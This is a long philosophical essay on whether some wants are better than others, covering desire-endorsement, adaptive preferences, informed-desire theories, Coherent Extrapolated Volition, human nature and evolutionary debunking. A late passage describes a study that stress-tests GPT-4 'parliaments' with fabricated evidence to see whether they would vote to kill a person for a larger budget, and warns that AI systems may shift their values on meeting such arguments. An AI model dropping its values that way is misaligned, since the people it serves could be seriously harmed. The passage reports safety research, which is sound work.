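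Yeoh, in *The Weirdness of Wanting*, explains why Cowen thinks the gap between what people choose and what makes them happy grows with wealth. If people can buy only rice, they buy it to relieve their hunger, and their choices make them happier. In a rich economy, people can choose to run marathons, make art or travel somewhere difficult. Yeoh largely agrees but doubts that the gap is new, since people in poor societies also chose sacrifice, ritual and revenge. He also suspects that advertising and algorithms cultivate many modern wants. If so, the gap may be between happiness and manipulated wants rather than between happiness and people's deepest projects.

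Yeoh adds a problem from the philosopher Larry Temkin, who argues that "better than" may itself be circular when people care about several values at once. In von Weizsäcker's example with A, B and C, each taste was consistent, and the circle arose because tastes changed. If Temkin is right, even a person with the fixed tastes that Stigler and Becker assume might have no consistent ranking.

Felt happiness could be used to check a chain of improvements from outside, but a fall in happiness may not mean that a life has become worse. Suppose the woman records her mood every evening, and the average falls from 8 at F to 7 at M and 5 at R. If a 7 means the same to her before and after her tastes change, which is hard to verify, she has willingly moved towards a less happy life. A hedonist would conclude that R is worse. But a couple might record the same fall as they go from no children to one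 and then to three, and still be right to think they had chosen well.

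## Judging wants by their history and by informed reflection

The woman who moved from evenings with friends to evenings of online gaming, and welcomed each step, would have been just as glad of the opposite change, so her satisfaction can't show which want is better. Since the 1970s philosophers have looked for other evidence in what people think of their own wants, how they came to have them, and what they would want if they knew much more. Many hoped to rank wants this way without first deciding which lives are good.

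### Wanting to want something

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people differ from other animals in having desires about their own desires. The woman has a first-order desire to play her game. If she also wishes that she did not want to play, she has a second-order desire. Frankfurt cares most about second-order volitions, his term for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves a person to act. To show the difference, he describes a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand them, but does not want to act on it.

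Frankfurt then compares addicts who crave the same drug. An unwilling addict hates his craving and wants to act on his desire to stay clean, while a "wanton" doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt says, in a passage quoted in teaching notes from Pomona College, that a person exercises freedom of the will by bringing his will into line with his second-order volitions. Even when the two agree, he can feel that he lacks this freedom if he realises that they agree only by "happy chance".

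Frankfurt's account suggests that a person's better wants are the ones she wants to act on. It doesn't rely on a list of worthwhile activities, and he allows that people may form these second-order volitions on a whim. The mathematician who counts blades of grass passes his test if she wants to act on her desire to count.

Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is just another desire. If the woman wants to play and also wants not to want to, it is unclear why the second desire should have more authority just because it is about the first. Adding a third-order desire raises the same question. Frankfurt thought that a person could end the series by identifying decisively with one of her desires. But Colburn (2011) reports in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that Watson and Irving Thalberg found this idea of identification too vague to support the theory.

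The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor thought that the terms in which a person judges her desires matter too. She might call a desire cowardly or generous, petty or dignified. Taylor called this strong evaluation, a term that *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* traces to a 1976 paper. Someone choosing between two cakes need only ask which she feels like eating. Taylor distinguishes the two kinds of choice by why the desires conflict. If the woman gives up her game because it leaves her no time to swim, a longer evening would let her do both. But a longer evening wouldn't resolve the conflict if she gives up the game because she has come to see her delight in humiliating strangers as petty. The profile *Charles Taylor* explains that he praised Frankfurt for breaking with the tradition of Locke and Hume, but thought Frankfurt's account of a person still lacked strong evaluation.

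Words like "petty" express thick values, which describe as well as evaluate, so the woman can find out that she used one wrongly, for example if the strangers were old friends who enjoyed the teasing. Such words give people more to argue about than a bare liking does. But she learned them from others, and in a community that calls a wife's reluctance "selfish" and her obedience "devoted", she will learn that ranking along with the words. Taylor also claimed that people without any framework of strong evaluations would be in crisis. *Human agents as strong evaluators* defends him against possible counterexamples from Owen Flanagan and Paul Johnston.

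### When upbringing trains the endorsement

A person's approval of her own want is poor evidence if someone else has trained her to approve. Marilyn Friedman, in an example that Colburn retells, imagines a woman brought up to want to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wants not to have such disobedient desires. Gerald Dworkin, whose view is close to Frankfurt's, defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's first-order desires and to accept or try to change them in the light of higher-order ones. By that standard, she should suppress her reluctance and do the dishes. Friedman thinks she may be more autonomous if she acts on her reluctance and tries to change the higher-order desire.

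Outside influence can shape higher-order desires, just as it shapes other desires. They may even be easier to shape, because parents, preachers and advertisers often talk about what kind of person to be. For instance, a games company could persuade its customers that a serious player is proud of playing every night.

John Christman answered in 1991 that a test of autonomy has to look at a desire's history. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions. In simpler words, a person is autonomous in relation to a desire if:

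1. She did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
2. Her lack of resistance did not come about under the influence of anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

If the obedient wife's parents punished every question about a wife's duties, her desire to obey fails the second condition, no matter how strongly she endorses it now. Christman can therefore agree with Friedman without saying that obedience is bad. But he must also accept that if a woman's parents encouraged her to question everything and she still grew up wanting to obey her husband, she is autonomous in wanting it.

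The violinist whose parent bullied her into playing, but who now loves the instrument, is a harder case for Christman. She resisted as a child, so her love of the violin seems to fail the first condition. Christman's later test is whether a person would feel alienated from a desire after reflecting on how she came to have it, and the violinist passes. But this version gives more weight to her present attitude, which her upbringing may have shaped, and its results depend heavily on what counts as distorting reflection. Terror and exhaustion clearly do. It is harder to say whether a happy childhood without books does, because every upbringing leaves some questions unasked.

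Mele also points out that the third condition covers only reflection on how a desire developed. Someone might acquire a desire sensibly and then keep it for irrational reasons. Christman told Mele that he wanted to require rationality in the present as well. In *Autonomy, Self Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman adds that such tests appear to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. The woman with the game may not know whether she first tried it out of curiosity or loneliness.

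Scanlon, an American moral philosopher, points out that one could instead call a desire truly part of someone because of its role in her life, whether or not she adopted it freely. The violinist's desire to play would then count as her own, because she has built her days and friendships around playing. The obedient wife's desires would count equally, so this test may help decide which wants are a person's own but not which are worth having.

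### Sour grapes and character planning

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster examined how circumstances can change what people want. In the fable that gives the book its title, a hungry fox who can't reach some grapes declares them sour and stops wanting them. Elster calls preferences formed this way adaptive. On his account, the change is an unconscious reaction to the pain of wanting something unattainable (LibreTexts, *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*).

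In the title chapter of *Sour grapes* (current edition 2016), Elster uses the fable of the fox and the grapes against utilitarians who judge policies by how far people get what they want. By that standard, keeping the fox out of the vineyard does him no harm, because he thinks the grapes are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced he can't have them.

The philosopher Richard Holton, in his preface to Elster, identifies two faults in this standard. If the fox's wants adapt completely, he will be satisfied whether the owner opens the vineyard or locks it, so the standard gives the owner no guidance. It also seems wrong to say that satisfying an adaptive preference is good enough, because the fox would have been better off with the grapes. Holton adds that the fable is slightly inaccurate because the fox has a false belief about the grapes, which Epicurus would have tried to correct.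 A fox who simply stopped wanting grapes would be making no mistake, and he is the harder case for anyone who judges welfare by desires.

Elster contrasts adaptation, in which people's wants change without their noticing, with character planning, in which people deliberately shape their wants to fit what they can have. A pianist who injures her hand may adapt by coming to feel that piano music was always dull. If she plans instead, she may keep her high opinion of the piano, accept that she can't play it, and set out to love singing. Elster observes that adaptation usually lowers people's opinion of what they can't have, often by more than necessary, whereas character planning usually raises their opinion of what they can have.

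Elster had trouble saying what separates adaptive preferences from planned ones. He treats autonomy as whatever remains once we set aside desires with irrational origins, and Colburn objects that this can't explain why adaptation is an irrational origin. Colburn finds three distinctions in Elster's text and rejects each of them. First, Elster calls adaptation a purely causal process, but planning has causes too. Second, he says that adaptation happens behind a person's back, but so does getting hungry, and a desire to eat can still be autonomous. Third, he says that drives shape adaptive preferences, while higher-order preferences shape planned ones. But a higher-order preference may lead Friedman's obedient wife to suppress her dislike of washing dishes without noticing.

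Colburn proposes instead that adaptation always involves covert influence, where the person is necessarily unaware of what explains her preference. The fox could hardly go on thinking the grapes sour while admitting that he thinks so because he can't reach them. By contrast, a hungry person can learn what causes hunger and still want to eat, and the pianist knows why she is trying to love singing. People can roughly test their own wants by asking whether they would still have them if they knew exactly how they got them. Millgram's car salesman did something like this when he remembered why he had come to like the extras. The test can miss some cases, since a habit may persist after a person discovers its cause.

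*Sour Grapes and Character Planning*, by Luc Bovens, distinguishes sour grapes from character planning by their results. According to its abstract, planning leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences and sour grapes does not. The fox still likes ripe grapes in general and has no reason to make an exception for the ones out of reach, while the pianist can find reasons for her new taste as she acquires it.

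Planning has limits too. Elster admits that his earlier work was too enthusiastic about people choosing their own character, and says it is hubris to think one can be the master of one's soul. People can't reach some states by aiming at them, as insomniacs discover when they try to fall asleep. The woman with the game can't simply decide to enjoy her friends' company again, but she can cancel her subscription and accept their invitations.

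A preference isn't necessarily bad because it formed as an adaptation to limited options. La Fontaine ends his version of "The Fox and the Grapes" by asking whether the fox's response was better than complaining, and perhaps it was, if the grapes really were out of reach. But if an owner had locked the grapes behind a gate, the fox's contentment wouldn't show that the owner was right to do so.

### Deprived women and the capabilities list

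Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* distinguishes Elster's complaint about autonomy from an objection raised by the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Sen and Nussbaum worried that when people learn to be content with very little, measures of satisfaction can hide how badly off they are. Sen cites a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did, although widows were generally more deprived.

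In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades while men moved on to better-paid work. She did not complain, because she saw no prospect of anything else. Nussbaum also describes women in Andhra Pradesh who did not consider themselves malnourished or their water dirty until a government programme gave them information about health. They then began to demand clean water. Information changed what these women wanted, but Jayamma is a harder case because she already knew what the men did and earned. A critic who says she wanted too little needs some standard besides her wants.

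Nussbaum's standard is a list of ten central capabilities:

- a life of normal length
- bodily health
- bodily integrity, including safety from assault
- the use of the senses, imagination and thought
- emotional attachment
- practical reason, the ability to plan one's own life
- affiliation with other people
- concern for other species
- play
- control over one's political and material environment

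She thinks that every government should bring its citizens up to a threshold in each of these, and that plenty of one does not make up for too little of another. She asks only that people have the opportunity, whether or not they use it. Someone with plenty of food may choose to fast, which is different from starving.

The list is much more useful for identifying deprivation than for ranking the wants of people who have enough. Jayamma's acceptance of her position is suspect because it helped to keep her below a threshold. But the woman with the game and a woman who loves opera may both be above every threshold, and then the list gives no reason to prefer either want.

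Nussbaum argues that people with different religions and philosophies could all accept the list as a basis for politics. She also appeals to what people want once they have had an opportunity, noting that women who have learned to read seldom wish they hadn't. This second argument resembles Mill's appeal to experienced judges and has the same weakness, because these women judge literacy by tastes that literacy helped to form.

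Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), objects that outsiders are too quick to see damaged wants where people are making reasonable bargains. Suppose a woman eats last and least, after her husband and sons. She may know she is hungry but keep quiet because her husband could throw her out for asking for more. An aid worker might mistake her silence for a belief that she deserves less food. If a full meal is worth 3 to her, and asking for it carries a one-in-five chance of losing a home worth 50, the expected loss of 10 outweighs the meal. She is then right to keep quiet, and she needs better options more than a change in what she wants.

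The aid worker could sometimes check by offering her a meal at a clinic, where eating would cause no trouble at home. If she eats it, she was probably bargaining. If she refuses because men ought to eat first, she may believe in the rule as well as obey it. A woman may also bargain over food while sincerely believing that her husband is entitled to beat her, so the aid worker can criticise one of her preferences without treating her as incapable of choosing.

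Khader still thinks that some adaptive preferences call for outside help. She means preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that the person formed in conditions that hinder flourishing, and that the person would probably give up in better conditions. Khader wants people from different cultures to work out together what basic flourishing includes, but she accepts that nobody could say which preferences are a problem without some idea of what it is.

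### Asking a better-informed self

Other philosophers tried to do without a list by asking what people would want if they had full information and reasoned clearly, an idea that comes from Mill's test. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt described a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, vividly and at the right moments, without anyone praising, blaming or persuading her. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive this procedure and irrational otherwise. Someone who avoids all dogs because one bit her in childhood might lose the aversion by dwelling on how few dogs bite.

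Brandt wanted to criticise desires without relying on any value judgement, and he largely succeeded. But a desire may survive because it is deeply ingrained, even if the facts don't support it. A horror of idleness acquired in early childhood might resist any amount of information about the benefits of rest, and it would then count as rational by his standard.

Peter Railton (1986) treats the informed self as an adviser. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, or that clear fluids would help him and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about Lonnie's body and situation and reasons without error. Lonnie-Plus has no use for some things that Lonnie needs, such as a guidebook, so what he wants for himself would be a poor guide for Lonnie. Railton therefore asks what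 Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want.

This works well for ordinary mistakes. But the woman with the game may not be ignorant of any fact like dehydration. To advise her, her informed self would have to know what each way of spending her evenings is like for someone who has grown used to it.

David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that any single adviser could know this about every life a person might lead. If the adviser samples the lives one after another, her memories of the earlier ones will affect how she experiences the later ones. In Sobel's example, a person who has already lived in a modern city can't experience an Amish life as someone who has known nothing else does. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, she must compare lives that she experienced with different tastes. It is unclear which taste she should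 use, or why she would be a good judge after recovering so many memories at once.

To compare the woman's three ways of spending her evenings, the adviser could sample them in six orders. If the order affects the adviser's final taste, there may be up to six informed selves, and they may disagree.

Rosati adds that people experience a life through their own character. To appreciate a performer's life from the inside, a very shy person might have to stop being shy. An adviser who had taken on enough different characters might no longer have any special authority for the shy person she is advising.

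Someone who likes Railton's approach can defend a weaker version of it. An adviser can recommend water without knowing what every life is like from inside. And if every informed self that could fairly count as the woman's own would prefer that she see her friends, that is a good reason to call seeing them better for her. But this ranks only some wants, and it may not settle the largest choices.

L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), finds a similar problem in choices that ordinary people make. Some experiences teach people what they could not have learned any other way, and some also change what they care about. Having a child can do both. Paul compares deciding whether to have a child to deciding whether to become a vampire. Everyone who has become one says that it is wonderful and that no human could understand it. They are sincere, but they judge it by standards they acquired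 when they became vampires.

Paul argues that someone deciding whether to have a first child can't make the decision by imagining what each life would be like for her and choosing the better one. Paul suggests that she might instead choose based on whether she wants to discover who she would become. Surveys of parents are useful evidence of how people feel after having children, but they don't settle how far those feelings should guide someone who doesn't yet share them.

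Someone who could build an informed self would still have to decide which experiences and arguments to give it. *On the limits of idealized values*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, considers an altruist who learns that reading a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or logical errors, would turn him into an egoist. Before reading it he may regard its effect as brainwashing, though afterwards he would regard it as insight. If the only things valuable for him are those his idealised self would value, no independent truth about value can settle whether that self should read the book.

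Carlsmith considers one possible sign that an influence is manipulative, that it would have worked whatever its content. An orator who can persuade people of anything is a suspicious influence. But people also become attached to whichever home town they grow up in, and few would call that brainwashing. A dangerous idea might also work only because of its particular content, in which case it would lack this sign.

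Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants a world of intricate machines and moving light that the present Carlsmith can't understand. This version tells him that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake, and Carlsmith can't tell whether this is wisdom or the opinion of an alien. He concludes that it is ultimately up to people how much authority they give such hypothetical selves.

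Some critics go further and argue that if a person's desires make things good for her, a theorist has no reason to correct them. A partial answer is that someone who drinks petrol because she thinks it is gin never wanted petrol. That justifies correcting her belief about what is in the glass, but not replacing her whole outlook. Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders have overlooked how much the roles of idealisation can differ.

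### Extrapolating the wishes of humanity

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the idea of an informed self to humanity as a whole. He was looking for a goal to give an AI far more intelligent than people, and he did not trust its programmers to write down the right moral principles on the first try. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is for A but his volition is for B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

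The AI would work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were "more the people we wished we were" and had spent longer growing up together. It would act where the results agree. The clause about the people we wish we were brings in second-order desires like those Frankfurt described. If Fred decides to kill Steve, whom he hates, but also hopes to become someone who doesn't hate anyone, Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

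People develop their values partly by living and arguing with one another, so Yudkowsky wants the AI to also predict how they would influence each other. He adds that extrapolated people might judge some influences not worth including, such as the search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. Excluding these influences could keep some manufactured wants out of the result. But the extrapolated people are themselves products of the extrapolation, so the AI needs an initial rule about which influences to include.

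Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. He thinks that people who want to help a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily accept. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". An AI could look further ahead, but Yudkowsky at first wanted it to be much more willing to heed a distant self's warnings than to follow its instructions. For example, if our distant selves would probably place an enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, he thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Later in the same essay, he decided that such rules might not belong in the AI's initial design.

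The plan requires some agreement among people's extrapolated wishes, but not a majority vote. A weak and confused preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. Where the future depends on decisions people have not yet made, the AI should leave options open, and if their wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should stop safely. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the possibility that human values do not converge as one of the proposal's main problems.

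Even one person's wishes might not converge. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, whose hunter-gatherer society has never heard of AI. He says Fred would need years of teaching before he could write an AI, and that different possible versions of Fred would probably write different ones. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts two people, a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief and a computer scientist absorbed in a mathematical puzzle.

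Optimists reply that people with very different outlooks already agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, and that many of their moral disputes are really about facts. *Convergence and compromise*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds this argument unconvincing. One weakness is that people can value wealth as a means to opposite ends. If one neighbour wants to be rich to build a casino and another wants to be rich to close it down, they will still disagree after learning more economics.

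In a later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the remedy depends on how widespread the disagreement is. If people agree that they don't want an AI to destroy them but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should protect them and do nothing about the toppings. If the method finds no agreement even about survival, its designers should suspect the method. This advice is sensible, but designers who follow it are judging the method partly by whether it gives the answers they expected. The article warns that if designers went through a dozen definitions, the first to pass would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. It also concedes that even a phrase like "know more" seems value-laden.

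In a 2023 note on the same page, Yudkowsky accepted an objection from Thomas Cederborg about people who genuinely want others to suffer. The objection concerns a procedure in which people bargain over the future, and a lottery makes one of them dictator if they fail to agree. Suppose that 99 people in 100 would create a heaven worth 1 to everyone, and the other would create a hell worth −100 to everyone else. For the majority, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would do slightly better to let the malicious minority use all the world's resources, provided it did no harm, than to risk the lottery. Yudkowsky took this as more than enough reason not to start the bargaining from such a lottery. Designers could instead exclude malicious wishes before the bargaining began, but they would then already be ranking some wants below others.

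### Where a view of good lives comes in

Suppose a woman wants above all to obey her husband, although her parents encouraged her to question the idea. She is healthy and educated, she knows how other women live, and she could leave without hardship. She is glad to have the desire, and it would survive Brandt's psychotherapy. Her desire passes the tests of Frankfurt, Christman, Colburn and Brandt. These tests don't require a view about which lives are good, so they give no grounds for criticizing a want that someone acquired freely and keeps knowingly. Taylor does need such a view, but he starts from the woman's own. If she calls her obedience loyal, a friend can argue that it is really servile, and she may come to agree.

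Railton and Yudkowsky also try to avoid judging her life from outside. They succeed with simple mistakes of fact, since giving Fred box B requires no theory of the good life. But the person she would become with fuller information could depend on which novels she reads and which lives she samples first, and neither facts nor logic seem to determine the right selection. A designer who prefers one version of her because it seems wiser is probably relying on a view of what makes a life good.

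Nussbaum and Khader openly rely on such a view, but theirs mostly concerns what anyone needs for a decent life. It justifies criticising the kiln where Jayamma worked, but gives them little reason to criticise the educated woman's desire to obey, because she has the capabilities on Nussbaum's list and is free to use them differently. Anyone who still thinks friendship or music is better to live for than obedience has to defend a much fuller account of the good human life, as Aristotle tried to do.

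## Whether human nature can still ground a ranking after Darwin

Aristotle could assume that each species has a fixed nature, but Charles Darwin argued in 1859 that species vary and gradually change into others. Philosophers who still rank wants by human nature have to explain what that nature is and why anyone should live by it.

### Foot on natural goodness and Hurka on capacities

The British philosopher Philippa Foot defended the objectivity of morality throughout her career, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018). In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she begins with plants and animals. A forester can say that an oak has good roots. If "good" only expressed approval or a recommendation, the forester would have to mean something like "choose these roots if you are an oak". Foot thought this absurd, as Land explains in *Natural Goodness in Philippa Foot (1920–2010)*.

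She relies instead on a kind of judgement that the American philosopher Michael Thompson had described, such as "Rabbits are herbivores". It describes how a species lives and allows for exceptions, as a three-legged cat doesn't refute the claim that cats have four legs. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Wolves hunt in packs, and this is how they get their food.
2. A wolf that eats with the pack but never joins the hunt therefore has a defect as a wolf, whatever anyone feels about it.
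3. Human beings need to trust one another and cooperate in order to live well.
4. A person who breaks promises whenever it suits her therefore has a defect as a human being.

On this view, a want is bad if acting on it goes against something people need to live well together, as with a swindler's wants. But human beings can live well in many ways, so the argument is much less help in deciding whether a person should want opera or online games.

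Thomas Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993) is more useful for that question. Hurka identifies human nature with the properties that are essential to human beings and that they could have only as living things. This rules out having mass, since stones have it too, and leaves bodily capacities, theoretical rationality and practical rationality. For Hurka, a life is better the more fully it develops these capacities. The listener's wish to understand a song would then be better than her wish for the next one to start, because understanding takes more thought.

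Von Kriegstein's *Perfection and Success* divides theories like Hurka's into three parts: the principle that developing and exercising the capacities central to human nature is good for a person, an account of which capacities are central, and an account of what developing them involves. Most supporters of these theories hope to describe human nature without value judgements, so that the principle is the only value judgement in the theory. Foot and Thompson do not share this hope, since they think the idea of a human form of life is evaluative from the start.

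### Hull and Kitcher

The philosopher of biology David Hull argued in 1986 that human beings have no essence. Biologists assign an animal to a species by its descent, not by a list of traits, and members of a species vary. Machery (2008), in *A Plea for Human Nature*, quotes Hull's concession that all the members of a species, and no others, may sometimes share a trait, though Hull called such cases "temporary, contingent and relatively rare". A child who never develops language is still human, and even if every living person could speak, that would be a fact about the present population, not a requirement for belonging to the species.

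This is a serious problem for Hurka, who needs essential properties. Foot can reply that her judgements allow for exceptions, but she still has to say which of them describe the human form of life, since people keep promises but also envy their neighbours and go to war. One could choose by biological function, on the common view that a trait's function is whatever effect made natural selection favour it. Odenbaugh (2017), in *Nothing in ethics makes sense except in the light of evolution?*, argues that this leads to implausible moral judgements. If selection favoured hostility to strangers, for example, a man who welcomed them would count as defective. Odenbaugh also argues that understanding function through cultural evolution doesn't help.

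Foot's defenders answer that she was not trying to derive ethics from biology. *The Grammar of Goodness in Foot's Ethical Naturalism* points out that she and Thompson use the everyday concept of a species, not the evolutionary one. Thompson (2007), in *Apprehending Human Form*, also argues against "an exaggerated empiricism" about how people know their own form of life. He holds that they don't study it only from outside, as they study jellyfish. This reply answers Odenbaugh's objection but weakens the case for using human nature to settle disputes, because two people who disagree about whether ambition belongs to a good human life can each claim to know that life from the inside.

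Kitcher (1999), in *Essence and Perfection*, attacks Hurka's choice of capacities. Hurka wants to explain why some activities are good by showing that they develop human nature, so he can't also pick out human nature by asking which activities are good. But a description of human beings that uses no value judgements includes much that seems not to matter. Our bodies can fight off infections, for example, but nobody thinks a life goes better the more infections a person fights off.

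A perfectionist can adjust the theory to leave out such capacities. Von Kriegstein replies that if perfectionists keep adjusting their account of human nature until it yields a list of goods they like, its fit with that list is no evidence for the theory. He thinks the theory has trouble even with knowledge and achievement, the goods it should explain best. Suppose two historians reason equally well from the documents they have, but one has a skilful forgery and reaches a false conclusion. Both have exercised their rationality to the same degree, so the theory can't explain why it was better to find the truth.

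Von Kriegstein leaves room for perfectionists to accept that result or to argue directly that developing human capacities is good. But a direct argument would have to give someone who doubts that these capacities matter a reason other than that they are human.

### Human nature without essences

Philosophers have responded to Darwin in three ways, according to the survey *Recent work on human nature*. Some defend essences, some would drop the concept of human nature, and others revise it. Edouard Machery, one of the revisers, defines human nature as the properties that humans tend to have as a result of the evolution of their species. Examples include walking on two legs, fear at a sudden noise, and the capacity to speak. A person may lack any of these and still be human, and other animals may share them. By this definition, the belief that water is wet is not part of human nature, even though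 nearly everyone holds it, because each person learns it from experience.

Machery's concept can correct some claims about where wants come from. If the wish for other people's esteem is widespread because of how humans evolved, upbringing and advertising can't fully explain it, although advertisers may determine which car people want in order to gain that esteem. But the concept gives no reason to approve of the wish. Machery says that there is nothing wrong with lacking a property that belongs to human nature, and that human nature may change. He gives bias against outsiders as an example of a trait that might belong to it.

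In *What's Left of Human Nature?* (2018), the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner divides the old concept into several. One concerns who counts as human, which she settles by descent, so a person can't lose her place in the species by failing to reason or speak. Kronfeldner worries about such exclusion because people have often used ideas of human nature to treat others as less than human. Another concept describes how humans typically live, and a third covers the biologically inherited resources that help to explain why they live that way. A planner can use the description of typical human life to predict that most children will want company, but not to judge whether a child who prefers to be alone has a worse want, because being unusual isn't a fault.

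Ramsey, in *Human Nature*, goes further and rejects sorting traits into those that belong to our nature and those that don't. On his view, human nature is how traits cluster. Knowing these clusters might help someone foresee what will come with a new want, but she would still have to judge the result.

### Street's dilemma for realists

Realists think some wants are better than others whatever anyone's attitudes are, even if human nature can't supply a standard. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that evolution makes this view hard to believe.

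People almost everywhere think they have reason to stay alive, owe more to their own children than to strangers, and should return favours. Creatures who believed the opposite would have left few descendants. Street thinks natural selection shaped such beliefs indirectly. It gave us basic tendencies, like a chimpanzee's inclination to groom those who groom it, and these strongly influenced what people came to believe. If humans had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that aren't their own, our considered views about children would probably be different.

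Realists must explain how evolutionary influences on our values relate to the independent truth about value. If the two are unrelated, our values could match that truth only by luck, the way a boat steered by wind and tides might reach Bermuda.

One could object that people can correct their values by reflecting on them. Street answers that nobody can assess one value judgement without relying on others. If evolution distorted the judgements people began with, it also distorted the ones they use to check them.

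Alternatively, realists can say that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truth about value, much as it favoured fast cheetahs. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks there is a better one. A person who burns her hand pulls it away without grasping any truth about reasons, and the reflex helps her survive. A feeling that one should return favours could help in the same way, by linking a situation to a useful response. This explanation is simpler because it doesn't need independent truths about value. Street also thinks it is clearer and better explains why people make these judgements and not others.

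In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the hypothesis Street rejects. He argues that the three main objections to it fail, so our moral attitudes could have tracked moral facts. David Enoch has developed a different reply, which doesn't require our ancestors to have grasped any moral facts. It assumes that survival is good. Selection pushed people towards judgements that helped them survive, so many of those judgements will be roughly true, just as two clocks can agree because someone set both by the same signal.

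Enoch's reply assumes that survival is good, and Street can say that evolution would have made us believe this whether or not it was true. Realists respond that we can't check all our beliefs at once without relying on some of them. For example, we can't show that eyesight is reliable without looking at something. This seems a fair defence of beliefs we have no particular reason to doubt, but Street thinks she has given us a reason to doubt our beliefs about value.

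The reply could support ranking health above a craving that ruins it, but it does little for the claim that poetry is better than push-pin, because survival hardly depends on which of them people prefer. Schools and social class probably had more influence on that ranking, and a version of Street's argument applies to their influence too.

Street is a constructivist. She thinks people can be wrong about what they have reason to do, because the answer depends on what they would conclude after making their judgements consistent with one another and with the facts. On her view, as on other constructivist views, a technology that shapes people's attitudes can also shape what they have reason to do.

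### Debunking arguments and AI systems

Arguments like Street's are called debunking arguments. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain them with the case of someone who believes baobab trees are native to Australia and then learns that a pill gave him the belief. The belief could still be true, but he no longer has good grounds for it.

Some philosophers use such arguments against particular values, like the wish for retribution or the belief that humans matter more than other animals. These narrower arguments could help to rank wants if they discredited some but not others. But it is hard to know where to stop applying them. Dale and Saad point out that an AI that learned to discount values rooted in tribal loyalty might go on to discount the importance of friends and family.

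Dale and Saad think developers will have to face these arguments whichever values they choose for an AI. Designing it to do what people want doesn't avoid the problem, since people may want it to consider the best evidence, including evidence about where their values came from. Hiding the arguments from the AI is also risky. Their premises are scattered through its training data, and a capable system that first encounters the arguments after training might change its values when nobody is prepared.

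One proposal is that an AI should err towards changing its values too little. If it wrongly ignores a good argument, people can correct it later, but if it wrongly accepts a bad one, a powerful system that had been safe might become dangerous. This is a sensible way to guard against catastrophe, but it also favours whatever wants people had when developers built the system, including any that advertisers had produced.

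To put this caution into practice, Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. In their illustration, three copies of GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral duties and a defender of common sense. Researchers give them fabricated evidence that evolution explains the belief that early death is bad. The AIs then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is imaginary. The parliament passes the test if at least one of them votes no.

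The protection depends on how differently the members think. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of falling for the argument. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three vote to kill is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If they share a weakness because they are copies of the same model, that chance could be as high as one in ten. Dale and Saad admit that the design suits only situations where doing nothing is fairly safe, which excludes driving on a motorway.

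### When people and their standards change together

Evolution usually takes many generations to change what people value, but a technology can do it in one. American regulators approved the first contraceptive pill in 1960. Until then, people often condemned sex outside marriage partly because it might produce a child whom nobody was ready to support. The pill made that much less likely, and many people who grew up with it came to think differently about sex, marriage and women's careers.

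The Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra and others call this techno-moral change. It makes a technology hard to assess in advance. Someone might have condemned the pill for encouraging sex outside marriage if they judged it by the prevailing morality of 1955, but praised it for the same effect if they used the standards common among its users in 1975. Swierstra and his colleagues suggest writing scenarios in which morals change along with the technology, so that people can at least discuss both standards before choosing.

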